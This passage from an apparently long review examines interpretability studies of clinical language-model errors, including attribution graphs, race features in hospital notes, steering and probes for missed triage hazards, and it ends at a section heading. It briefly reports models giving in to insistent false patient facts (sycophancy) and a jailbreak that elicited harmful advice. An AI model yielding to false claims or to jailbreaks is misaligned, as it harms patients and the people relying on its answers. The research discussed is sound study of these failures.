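In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku a description of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked Haiku which one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

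Features for preeclampsia were active even though the prompt did not contain the word. According to the graph, their strongest input came from features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure, and the other findings contributed less. The preeclampsia features activated features for further symptoms of the condition, including the two that Haiku suggested. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause this kind of pain, were active too. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that if the model had merely parroted medical text, the connections would have run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances".

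Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the preeclampsia features in the real model. The features for symptoms of preeclampsia switched off, and Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

The change in the model's answer is stronger evidence than the change in the symptom features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that with attention held fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to appear, because the experiment largely repeats the calculations used to build the graph. The answer could have stayed the same, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to make it name a symptom of the rival diagnosis. The researchers had also chosen their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

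The experiment is weaker evidence that the preeclampsia features were necessary. In similar experiments, the Anthropic team often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero did not change the output much. A strongly negative value may steer the model away from preeclampsia, rather than just remove the features' influence. The features probably helped produce the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without them.

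Haiku's answer was also good, so the case does not explain an error. Lindsey and colleagues call it "a single, brief case study" with textbook symptoms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* concludes that such a graph can justify only local trust, meaning trust in this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

In another, less clear case, a 45-year-old man had been getting more tired and breathless for a month, and his ankles were swollen in the evenings. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure, with input from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness. It also contained features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but these received only weak input from any of his symptoms.

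Haiku's written explanation was that chest pain would point to a more acute and possibly life-threatening condition. A cardiologist might well say the same, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the danger had influenced the answer, or whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the two diagnoses.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter. Some of the reasons they failed on the other prompts are especially relevant to missed diagnoses.

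By default, a graph includes only active features. If Haiku had missed the preeclampsia because the relevant features never became active, the graph would not have shown them. An investigator who suspected preeclampsia could add the missing features by hand, or compare the graph with one for a similar patient whom the model diagnosed correctly.

Lindsey and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to explain a real error, though not a clinical one. When they asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They had already compared prompts about known and unknown people and found features that make the model say it cannot answer. Other features, active for familiar names, suppress these "can't answer" features. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the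 "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Haiku probably made the error because Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress its usual response that it cannot answer.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why the model moved information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but left out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Much of the research on medical errors uses multiple-choice exams, where a graph could similarly leave out how the model chose its answer.

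Error terms, which stand for the activity that the features don't capture, can hide part of what caused an answer. When Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, error terms accounted for almost all of the activity on the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace why it refused. Clinical notes full of abbreviations might cause a similar problem. Even when the features are readable, the graph only approximates their effects. Across 20 prompts, its estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation in the real model. Predictions of a change's effects were much worse many layers after the change.

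Reading a graph takes a trained person an hour or two. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features instead. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it recovered the unstated intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the descriptions as well, and found groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for building the graphs, so a hospital that runs an open-weight model could try the method on that model's errors.

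### A race feature in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) started from a suspected cause rather than a particular answer. They asked whether a patient's race influences a model's predictions when it should not. They studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained.

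The researchers ran the models on discharge summaries of patients recorded as Black or white. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race. For each summary, they took each feature's highest value across all tokens and trained a linear probe to predict the patient's race from these values. In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to the term "African-American". This feature alone separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. If the summaries mentioned race more often for Black patients, explicit mentions could account for part of this separation.

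The feature also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More worryingly, it responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

Many other features had published labels that made little sense for clinical text, because the labels were based on general text. A feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements, and one labelled as about highway development responded to blood vessels and dialysis, probably because of words like "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write a new description of each feature, based on ten clinical passages that activated it strongly and ten that did not. They scored each description by how well it identified activating passages among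 new ones.

An investigator who relies on the old labels might report that a model missed a complication because of a feature about car repairs. The new labels could also mislead, because the first feature responds to replacing things in general, and a label that mentions only medical procedures hides the fact that the model treats them as similar to other kinds of replacement.

### Steering the race feature

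To find out whether the feature affects predictions, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The prompt required the models to write the patient's race first, then "yes" or "no", then their reasoning. The researchers steered the race feature r by changing its value z_r to

z′_r = z_r + α × z_max,

where z_max is the highest activation of any feature on that input and α sets the strength. They repeated the experiment with a feature for white patients.

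| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of "yes" answers, Black feature | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Change in share of "yes" answers, white feature | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Outputs that named the patient as Black, Black feature | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Outputs that named the patient as white, white feature | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A change of 0.80 means that the share of patients who received a "yes" rose by 80 percentage points. The white feature usually made the models write that the patient was white but hardly changed their predictions, so naming a race was not enough to raise the predicted risk.

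The comparison between the two features is not quite even. Ahsan and Wallace could not find a feature for white people in the middle layers, where "white" features also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so they used later layers. This left fewer layers in which the change could affect the answer. In the larger model, they used an α of 0.9 for the white feature and 0.06 for the Black one. They chose the strength partly by how often it produced a "yes", though on a separate set of 100 notes.

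More importantly, the steering may have changed more than the patient's race, which is all Ahsan and Wallace describe it as changing. The same feature responds to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police, so raising it may, in effect, have given the patient a violent history. In the larger model, the share of "yes" answers rose by 80 percentage points, but only 78 percent of the outputs described the patient as Black, so at least a few predictions changed without that label. Writing "Race: African American" into the unsteered model's answer would test how much of the effect came from the label alone.

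### Reasons that never mentioned race

Ahsan and Wallace searched the steered models' reasoning for racial terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication, so a clinician reading its reasoning would not learn that a race feature had changed the prediction.

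A keyword search can miss indirect references, though. A model might express the association without a racial term by mentioning a patient's "background" or a supposed criminal record. In Young's data from the hint experiments described earlier, a panel of language models judged that about a third of the chains in which a phrase search had found no acknowledgement did contain one. The panel may have been too lenient, but a similar check on the Gemma outputs would be worthwhile. The required format may also have reduced mentions of race, since a model that had just written the patient's race would have been less likely to mention it again.

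### Removing race features

If a race feature causes biased outputs, removing it should reduce the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tested this on a simple task: they had models write a short description of an invented patient with a given condition. Before any change, most of these patients were Black. The table shows the share of Black patients after they either told the models to avoid stereotypes or set the race feature to zero.

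| Condition (model) | No change | Feature removed | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine fibroids (Gemma 2 9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |
| Cocaine abuse (Gemma 2 2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (Gemma 2 2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |

The feature therefore partly determined the race of the invented patients. The results differed on real clinical tasks. Ahsan and Wallace added either "African-American" or "white" to existing notes and asked whether each patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. For another set of cases, they asked whether the patient should receive pain medication. The patient's race shifted the margin between "yes" and "no" by 0.15 to 0.51 in all five combinations of task and model. The shifts did not always disadvantage Black patients, as the smaller model was more likely to offer them pain medication.

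This time the researchers removed every feature they could link to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The margin between "yes" and "no" changed by at most 2.9 percent. The gap between Black and white patients shrank slightly for fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy, by 0.05 and 0.03, and did not change in the other three combinations. Removing race features from five layers at once did not reduce the gap further. Instructing the model to ignore race reduced the gap in four of the five combinations, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making "yes" more likely for white patients.

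The stated race affected these predictions, but the features that Ahsan and Wallace had identified as racial were not necessary for most of the effect. One possible reason is that other features also carry the same information. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks. If so, removing it could also remove information that the model needs for a diagnosis.

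### Evidence from other models

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct. When the model invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94 percent were female. The researchers recorded the activation for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and patched it into a single layer while the model processed the name of the disease. This had little effect at normal strength, but at double strength every invented patient was male.

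Race was harder to change. Patches affected it at both early and middle layers, and worked better when the researchers patched several neighbouring layers at once. This fits the weak results from removing race features in Gemma. It also suggests that results for one attribute may not carry over to another, even in the same model.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked for neurons associated with race in three open-weight models. They asked the models to choose a patient's race from three options, based on sentences from clinical notes that gave only indirect clues, such as the patient's language or country of origin. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers then made the activations of groups of race-associated neurons strongly negative by multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5. Changing the neurons tied to explicit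 words such as "Asian" eliminated each model's most common error. In Qwen2.5-7B, it corrected every wrong prediction.

These results show that the neurons can change the answer, but their activations suggest that they may not have caused the errors. In Llama, the neurons for explicit Asian terms already had a negative average activation when the model wrongly answered "Asian", so they mostly reduced support for that answer, and the intervention strengthened this effect. In Qwen, the corresponding neurons were highly active in the errors, averaging 5.85, but they averaged 6.04 for white patients whom the model labelled correctly. They therefore don't explain why the model mislabelled only some white patients.

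Hu and colleagues note that Llama's neurons for indirect clues to Asian identity were more active than those for explicit terms but had less influence on the answer. They did not test whether any of these neurons affect a diagnosis or treatment.

Studies also disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are for finding causes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined credit decisions and found that steering with demographic information changed them, but its sparse autoencoders did not identify any race features, possibly because the information was spread over many features or the autoencoders were too small. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) tied features to diagnostic labels assigned by experts and found that a sparse autoencoder's direction was more effective than the alternatives at changing the model's behaviour. It also found that the place where a probe best detects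 a clinical concept can differ from the place where changing it works best. An investigator who locates a diagnosis with a probe may therefore intervene in the wrong layer and wrongly conclude that the diagnosis had no influence.

### Activations that no patient would produce

Steering can also mislead by pushing a model into states it would never reach on its own. In the toy triage network, the patient with thirst and vomiting has an activation of (1.5, 0, 1.0), a crisis reading of 1.8 and an urgency total of 0.4. Adding three times the crisis direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) changes the activation to (3.9, 0, 2.8) and raises the urgency total to 1.06, so the network now advises going to the emergency department.

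The experiment raised the crisis reading to 4.8, but no combination of the network's three symptoms can produce a reading above 1.8. Within that range, the crisis direction can add at most 0.4 to the urgency total, which is never enough to trigger emergency advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this direction controls the advice given to real patients.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often move activations outside their natural distribution. All three popular kinds they tested did so. Even values that are normal individually can form an unnatural combination. Suppose the natural activations for one diagnosis fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from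 its centre.

Some of these departures are harmless, because they do not affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues built small examples in which such a pathway produced the behaviour the researcher's hypothesis predicted, even though the model normally worked differently. They also note that some of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments multiplied features by as much as 15.

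The race studies contain some direct signs that the interventions disrupted the model. When Hu and colleagues raised their multiplier from 5 to 20, Qwen answered "Unknown" in 63 percent of cases. Ahsan and Wallace tried to avoid such damage by checking perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to another language model, but a model can produce fluent text from an unnatural internal state. Their small α does not rule this out either, because it is relative to the most active feature, whose activation may be far higher than the race feature ever reaches. It would be better to compare the intervention with the race feature's usual range in notes about Black patients.

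*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes steering as "controlled" damage to the model that is still useful for checking whether a feature's label is right. Researchers can limit the damage. Grant and colleagues trained one type of intervention to keep activations closer to their natural distribution without losing accuracy. The method in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface on which natural ones lie, instead of in a straight line that may leave that surface.

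The simplest precaution when testing a clinical error is to set features only to values seen in real patients. If a model told a patient with ketoacidosis to wait, an investigator could raise the model's ketoacidosis feature to the level seen in similar patients whom it had sent to the emergency department. If that corrected the advice, and equally large changes to unrelated features did not, a weak representation of the disease would be a plausible cause of the error. If the correction required a level several times higher than in any real patient, the error would probably have another cause.

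## Attempts to correct clinical errors from inside the model

If an explanation correctly identifies what went wrong inside a model, acting on it should often repair the error. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, sets three conditions for counting a changed answer as a repair. The new answer must be right, the change must spare decisions that were already correct, and the whole confidence interval, not just the best estimate, must clear a threshold set in advance. A method that catches ten missed emergencies but makes the model miss ten it had caught shifts the harm to other patients without reducing it.

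### Four methods on 400 patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct missed hazards in medical triage. A physician on the team wrote 200 short patient messages, and another 200 came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction, an overdose or a risk of suicide.

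The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, and Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 named medical concepts. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent) and Steerling 51 (35 percent).

Basu and colleagues then tried four methods of correction:

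1. In Steerling, they overwrote the values of 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard.
2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in the hazards that Qwen had caught.
3. They used the logit lens to choose layer 22 of Qwen, and pushed its activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for caught ones.
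4. They made the same kind of push at layer 23, where a linear probe best separated hazards from harmless messages.

Both pushes follow the formula

h′ = h + α × (h̄_caught − h̄_missed) / ‖h̄_caught − h̄_missed‖,

where h is the activation, h̄ is an average over messages and α is the strength. Basu and colleagues call the push at layer 22 activation patching and the one at layer 23 truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering, but the two differ mainly in how the researchers chose the layer. The Steerling results below cover only the physician-written messages.

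| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to a high but natural value | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
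| Qwen, patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, TSV, α = 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Qwen, TSV, α = 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

The strong TSV push worked best, but it left 76 percent of the misses uncorrected. A random direction did net harm at a strength of 5, so the direction of the push probably mattered. However, the researchers calculated the TSV direction from the same hazards on which they tested it, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a push that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everybody would appear to fix every miss without causing any errors. Qwen had correctly cleared 216 harmless messages, and the published steering results do not show how many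 of these it would flag after the push.

The Steerling results are harder to interpret. Switching off hazard concepts should, if anything, have caused more misses, yet it "fixed" 17, and switching off random concepts fixed 26. The targeted concepts were nearly inactive to begin with, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the intervention was small. Basu and colleagues mention using deterministic output only for the two pushes in Qwen. If Steerling chose its words partly at random, some answers may have changed just because the researchers ran it again. Running it a second time without any intervention would show how many answers change by chance.

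### The gap between the probe and the answers

Basu and colleagues' main finding is that a linear probe on Qwen's layer 23 activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2 percent, but Qwen's replies flagged only 45.1 percent of the hazards. They subtract the second figure from the first and describe the result as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. If that is right, Qwen recognised nearly every hazard, and most of its errors arose between recognising the danger and writing the reply.

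The subtraction mixes two different measures, because only sensitivity depends on a cut-off. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96 percent of the messages correctly, and Qwen's replies were right for 281 of the 400 (70 percent), a gap of 26 percentage points.

The two sources of messages also gave the probe a shortcut. Hazards made up 132 of the 200 physician-written messages but only 12 of the 200 real ones. Suppose a classifier could tell only who wrote a message, and gave every physician-written one the higher score. It would rank a random hazard above a random harmless message whenever the hazard was physician-written and the harmless message was real:

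132/144 × 188/256 = 0.673.

The two messages would tie whenever they came from the same source:

132/144 × 68/256 + 12/144 × 188/256 = 0.305.

Ties count half, so a classifier with no medical knowledge would have an AUROC of 0.673 + 0.305/2, or about 0.83. Basu and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from the published counts. The same classifier would have an accuracy of 80 percent, higher than Qwen's.

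Testing the probe separately on each source would remove the shortcut, but the appendix reports each layer's results only for all 400 messages together. Even so, the probe must have used something besides the source. An AUROC of 0.982 means that it misordered about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless message. Both messages were physician-written in 8,976 of these pairs, and even if every mistake fell among them, the probe would have ordered roughly 92 percent of those pairs correctly. For the real messages, which included only 12 hazards, the same reasoning guarantees an AUROC of only about 0.7.

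Beyond that, the probe may have used little more than vocabulary. It already reached an AUROC of 0.964 at the first layer listed, before Qwen had done much processing. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole message, so a probe at that depth mostly has access to which words the message contains. Later layers raised the AUROC by only 0.018. Without a comparison with a classifier trained on the words alone, "knowledge" is too strong a word for what the probe found.

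In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) ran a related test without the mixture of sources. They tested three newer models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, on 60 vignettes reconstructed from the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health. A probe using activations from the whole vignette separated emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. At the last token before the models had to choose one of four lettered options, the AUROC was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53, close to chance, for Qwen3-8B.

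Signs of an emergency can therefore be easy to detect in the activations for the patient's description but hard to detect where the model starts its answer. Basu and colleagues' probe used the whole message, while both of their interventions acted on the last token, so the probe's success doesn't show that the information was available there.

### Some of the misses were probably not misses

Basu and colleagues' prompt told the models that a care coordinator had shared the patient's message, so it was natural for Qwen to write "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The scoring program counted such a reply as a miss because it looked for "call your doctor" and similar phrases. A refined list of phrases raised Qwen's sensitivity from 45 to 73 percent and reduced its misses from 79 to 39. About half of the errors the researchers had been trying to correct may therefore have been correct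 answers in unexpected words. The hazards also included 21 privacy problems, for which a good reply might not mention a doctor.

Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring did not bias their estimates of the interventions' effects, because the same program scored the replies before and after. But its scores also determined which hazards counted as caught or missed, and both pushes are built from the difference between those two groups. Part of that difference may be whether a reply addresses the patient or the coordinator. If so, some of the 19 "fixed" misses could be changes of wording, which rereading the replies would reveal.

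The required answer format can also create errors. Gemma 3 4B chose the right level of urgency in 55 percent of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' vignettes when it had to pick a letter and in 72 percent when it could write freely. The 12B model did better with letters, at 82 percent compared with 72 percent for free text. In the 14 cases that the 4B model got right only in free text, the letter it picked meant "see a doctor in a few weeks" when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. Reshuffling which letter stood for which option raised the 4B model's accuracy to 70 percent. An investigator would probably not have found a medical cause for those 14 errors.

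### Weak and strong tests of sparse autoencoders

The complete failure of the sparse autoencoder in Basu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence against the method. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Bouzid and colleagues had used 34.7 million activations for a dictionary of the same size. Basu and colleagues' autoencoder was also hardly sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active on each token, while other recent versions allow 64 or 100. Changing 20 features out of so many might have little effect, even if the labels were right.

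No detection changed in any condition, including the one with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's later layers compensated for the intervention. That is possible, but their method also replaced the original activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which would normally alter at least a few replies by accident. The intervention may therefore not have reached the model. A positive control that uses the same code to steer something known to be steerable could rule that out.

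Better autoencoders have given mixed results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the autoencoders Google released for Gemma 3. Removing or steering features linked to the multiple-choice format in the 4B model changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, had more success with three models that write chest X-ray reports. They switched off about 500 candidate features one at a time and counted the errors in the resulting reports, instead of choosing features by their association with errors. They then suppressed the features whose removal had reduced errors and doubled those whose removal had increased errors. A combined measure of report quality rose by 5 to 17 percent relative to each model's starting score.

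For the model RadVLM, the error counts on about 3,300 test images were less encouraging:

| Type of error | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 | 16,014 |

On the first collection of X-rays, steering recovered 654 missed findings but added 1,112 false ones. The score improved because it rewards a recovered finding more than it penalizes a false one. On a second collection, the same settings reduced total errors by 713. Sparse autoencoder features can change what a clinical model reports, but on the first collection they made it more likely to report findings in general, not better at detecting the ones it had missed. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* also reports a gain on a different task, sorting cases into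 broad ICD-9 disease groups.

### Directions that detect and directions that control

Some errors look easy to correct because the model usually gets the same question right. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to medical exam questions that it answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from other kinds with 72 percent accuracy, but always guessing the more common kind would have been right 67 percent of the time.

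Liu then tried 29 variants of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The code worked, since it could steer the model towards refusing requests, and steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers in the runs that Liu examined closely. Erasing the direction associated with these errors corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, while erasing random directions made little difference on average. Liu interprets this to mean that the direction overlaps with activity the model needs for answering questions. A small network trained to make more complicated edits did better, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong.

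A direction that detects something can also be almost unrelated to the one that changes behaviour. Researchers measure this with the cosine of the angle between two directions u and v,

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the toy triage network's crisis direction and output weights, the cosine is 0.145, an angle of about 82 degrees.

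Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found nearly the same angle in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, outside medicine. They asked it questions about invented places, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. A probe distinguished invented names from real ones perfectly, but the detecting direction was about 83 degrees from the one that made the model decline to answer. Steering along another direction that detected invented names equally well made the model fabricate more answers. A single direction could both detect and control a simpler behaviour, whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along a probe's direction corrected no factual errors in any of seven models, at any of six strengths.

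### Steering a model to resist pressure

Steering has worked much better when the model already had the right answer and only needed to keep it. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) asked models about facts in 200 hospital records and then contradicted them with growing insistence. A user might claim that a patient's potassium was 6.2 when the record showed 4.2, and a model that accepted the claim could recommend an unnecessary treatment.

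Their method changes an activation h to

h′ = h + a × g(x) × d,

where d is a direction from giving in towards standing firm, a is the strength, and g(x) is a detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the latest message pressures the model. A second detector and direction deal with false claims. When neither detector responds, the model runs as usual.

Without steering, MedGemma 1.5 4B gave in during 570 of 600 conversations. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in sooner in 12. Gemma 3 12B held out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48. Holding out against a true correction would be dangerous, so Tripathi and colleagues also gave each model 100 wrong answers and asked it to recheck the record. MedGemma rejected the information in the record in two cases and Gemma in none.

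The error in this result is giving in, rather than missing a diagnosis. Correcting it needs no medical insight, because the correct fact is in the record and the model usually stated it at the start. The case of the relative who plays down an asthma attack is harder, because the remark comes before the model has reached a conclusion. The largest commercial models may not need such steering, since o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 never gave in during a smaller comparison on ten records.

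### Trajectory-Guided Steering

One recent method improves diagnoses without searching the model's internal representations for a disease, a bias or a habit. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, such as diabetes or gout. They asked every question twice, once stating that the patient was male and once female. Gender has no bearing on whether these summaries document the diseases, but changing the stated gender changed the answer for hypertension in 53.5 percent of cases.

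The method uses the logit lens to calculate the margin of "yes" over "no" at two depths. The early margin, m_e, comes from around the layer where the model first shows a clear preference, and the late margin, m_l, from the last layer. A correction e then follows from four rules:

- If the margins favour different answers, e = 0.
- If both favour the same answer and the late margin is larger in size by more than a threshold τ, e = m_e, which reinforces that answer.
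- If both favour "yes" but the margin has not grown by more than τ, e = −m_e, which opposes it.
- If both favour "no" and the margin has not grown by more than τ, e = 0.

The final margin m becomes m + 2αe. Sakib and colleagues set both α and τ to 0.5 for their main results, so the correction adds e to the margin. Suppose the early margin is 1.0 and the late margin is 0.9. The preference for "yes" has not grown, so the new margin is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the answer becomes "no". If the late margin had been 1.2, the correction would have reduced it to 0.2 and the answer would have stayed "yes".

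It is harder to explain why reinforcement corrects errors, because adding to a margin cannot turn a "no" into a "yes". Sakib and colleagues found that in most errors of this type, the margins already favoured the right answer but the model wrote something else. The prompt also allowed the answer "Questionable", so some of the corrected errors may have been hedged answers that became definite.

Trajectory-Guided Steering fixed 17.7 percent of the errors and broke 1.3 percent of the correct answers. Because the model was right far more often than wrong, this meant roughly 390 answers fixed and 190 broken, a net gain of 201 that raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The gain was modest, but the alternatives did worse. Asking the model for a chain of thought fixed 35.7 percent of the errors but broke 47.5 percent of the correct answers. Shifting every margin by the same amount broke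 more answers than it fixed at every strength tested. Trajectory-Guided Steering also produced net gains on Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B.

Across the 16 diseases, the share of summaries whose answer depended on gender fell from 25.1 to 21.5 percent. It fell from 53.5 to 38.0 percent for hypertension and from 35.1 to 21.5 percent for diabetes, but rose by more than three percentage points for venous insufficiency and high triglycerides. For those two diseases, the method also introduced more errors than it corrected.

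This procedure does not give clinicians an explanation they can check. If it changes a missed diabetes diagnosis to "yes", the only explanation available is that the model's preference for that answer grew between two layers. It does not show whether the model had overlooked the insulin prescriptions or reacted to the word "female".

### Explaining an error and correcting it are separate achievements

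In the toy triage network, a correction can produce the right advice for the wrong reason. For the patient with thirst and vomiting, adding 0.5 to unit B, which responds to a drooping face, raises the urgency total by 1.5 × 0.5, from 0.4 to 1.15, which is above the cut-off of 1. The advice is now right, but only because the added activation partly mimics a sign of stroke. It would be wrong to infer that the network had missed such a sign in this patient.

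A true explanation of an error may not identify anything to steer. The toy network's fault is in the weights of its last step. Steering does not change weights, so this kind of error calls for training. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features during training to make a model rely less on quirks of how clinicians write their notes.

A failed correction is evidence against an explanation only if the method could have worked. For a successful correction to support the explanation, unrelated changes of the same size must fail to correct the error. Basu and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet either standard well enough to show whether Qwen internally detected the hazards its answers missed.

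The question remains unsettled for the largest models, because the biggest model steered in the experiments of Basu, Fraile Navarro, Liu, Nooralahzadeh, Tripathi, Sakib and their colleagues had 12 billion parameters. The closest evidence from frontier models comes from the text they generate. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it in 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items, depending on the model. A model can mention a step without favouring it, so these figures may overstate how often a model recognised the right treatment but failed to recommend it.

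A signal that cannot correct errors may still help people find them. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. Sending them back to the model instead may not help. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which did not use clinical tasks, asking a model to revise the answers a probe had flagged lowered its accuracy by 3 percent. Liu tested such a monitor on medical questions, using a probe trained to predict whether an answer was correct. When the model withheld the 40 percent of answers the probe rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3 percent. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts reached 72.7 percent without withholding any answers. The probe's AUROC on the test questions was only 0.61, so many wrong answers would still have passed as reliable.

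## Training models to put activations into words

A probe tests for one thing that a researcher chose in advance, and an attribution graph is slow to read. A clinician reviewing a missed diagnosis would rather have a few plain sentences about what the model represented when it gave its advice. Several research groups have trained language models to write such sentences from activations. These are easy to read but can contain invented details.

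### How a natural language autoencoder works

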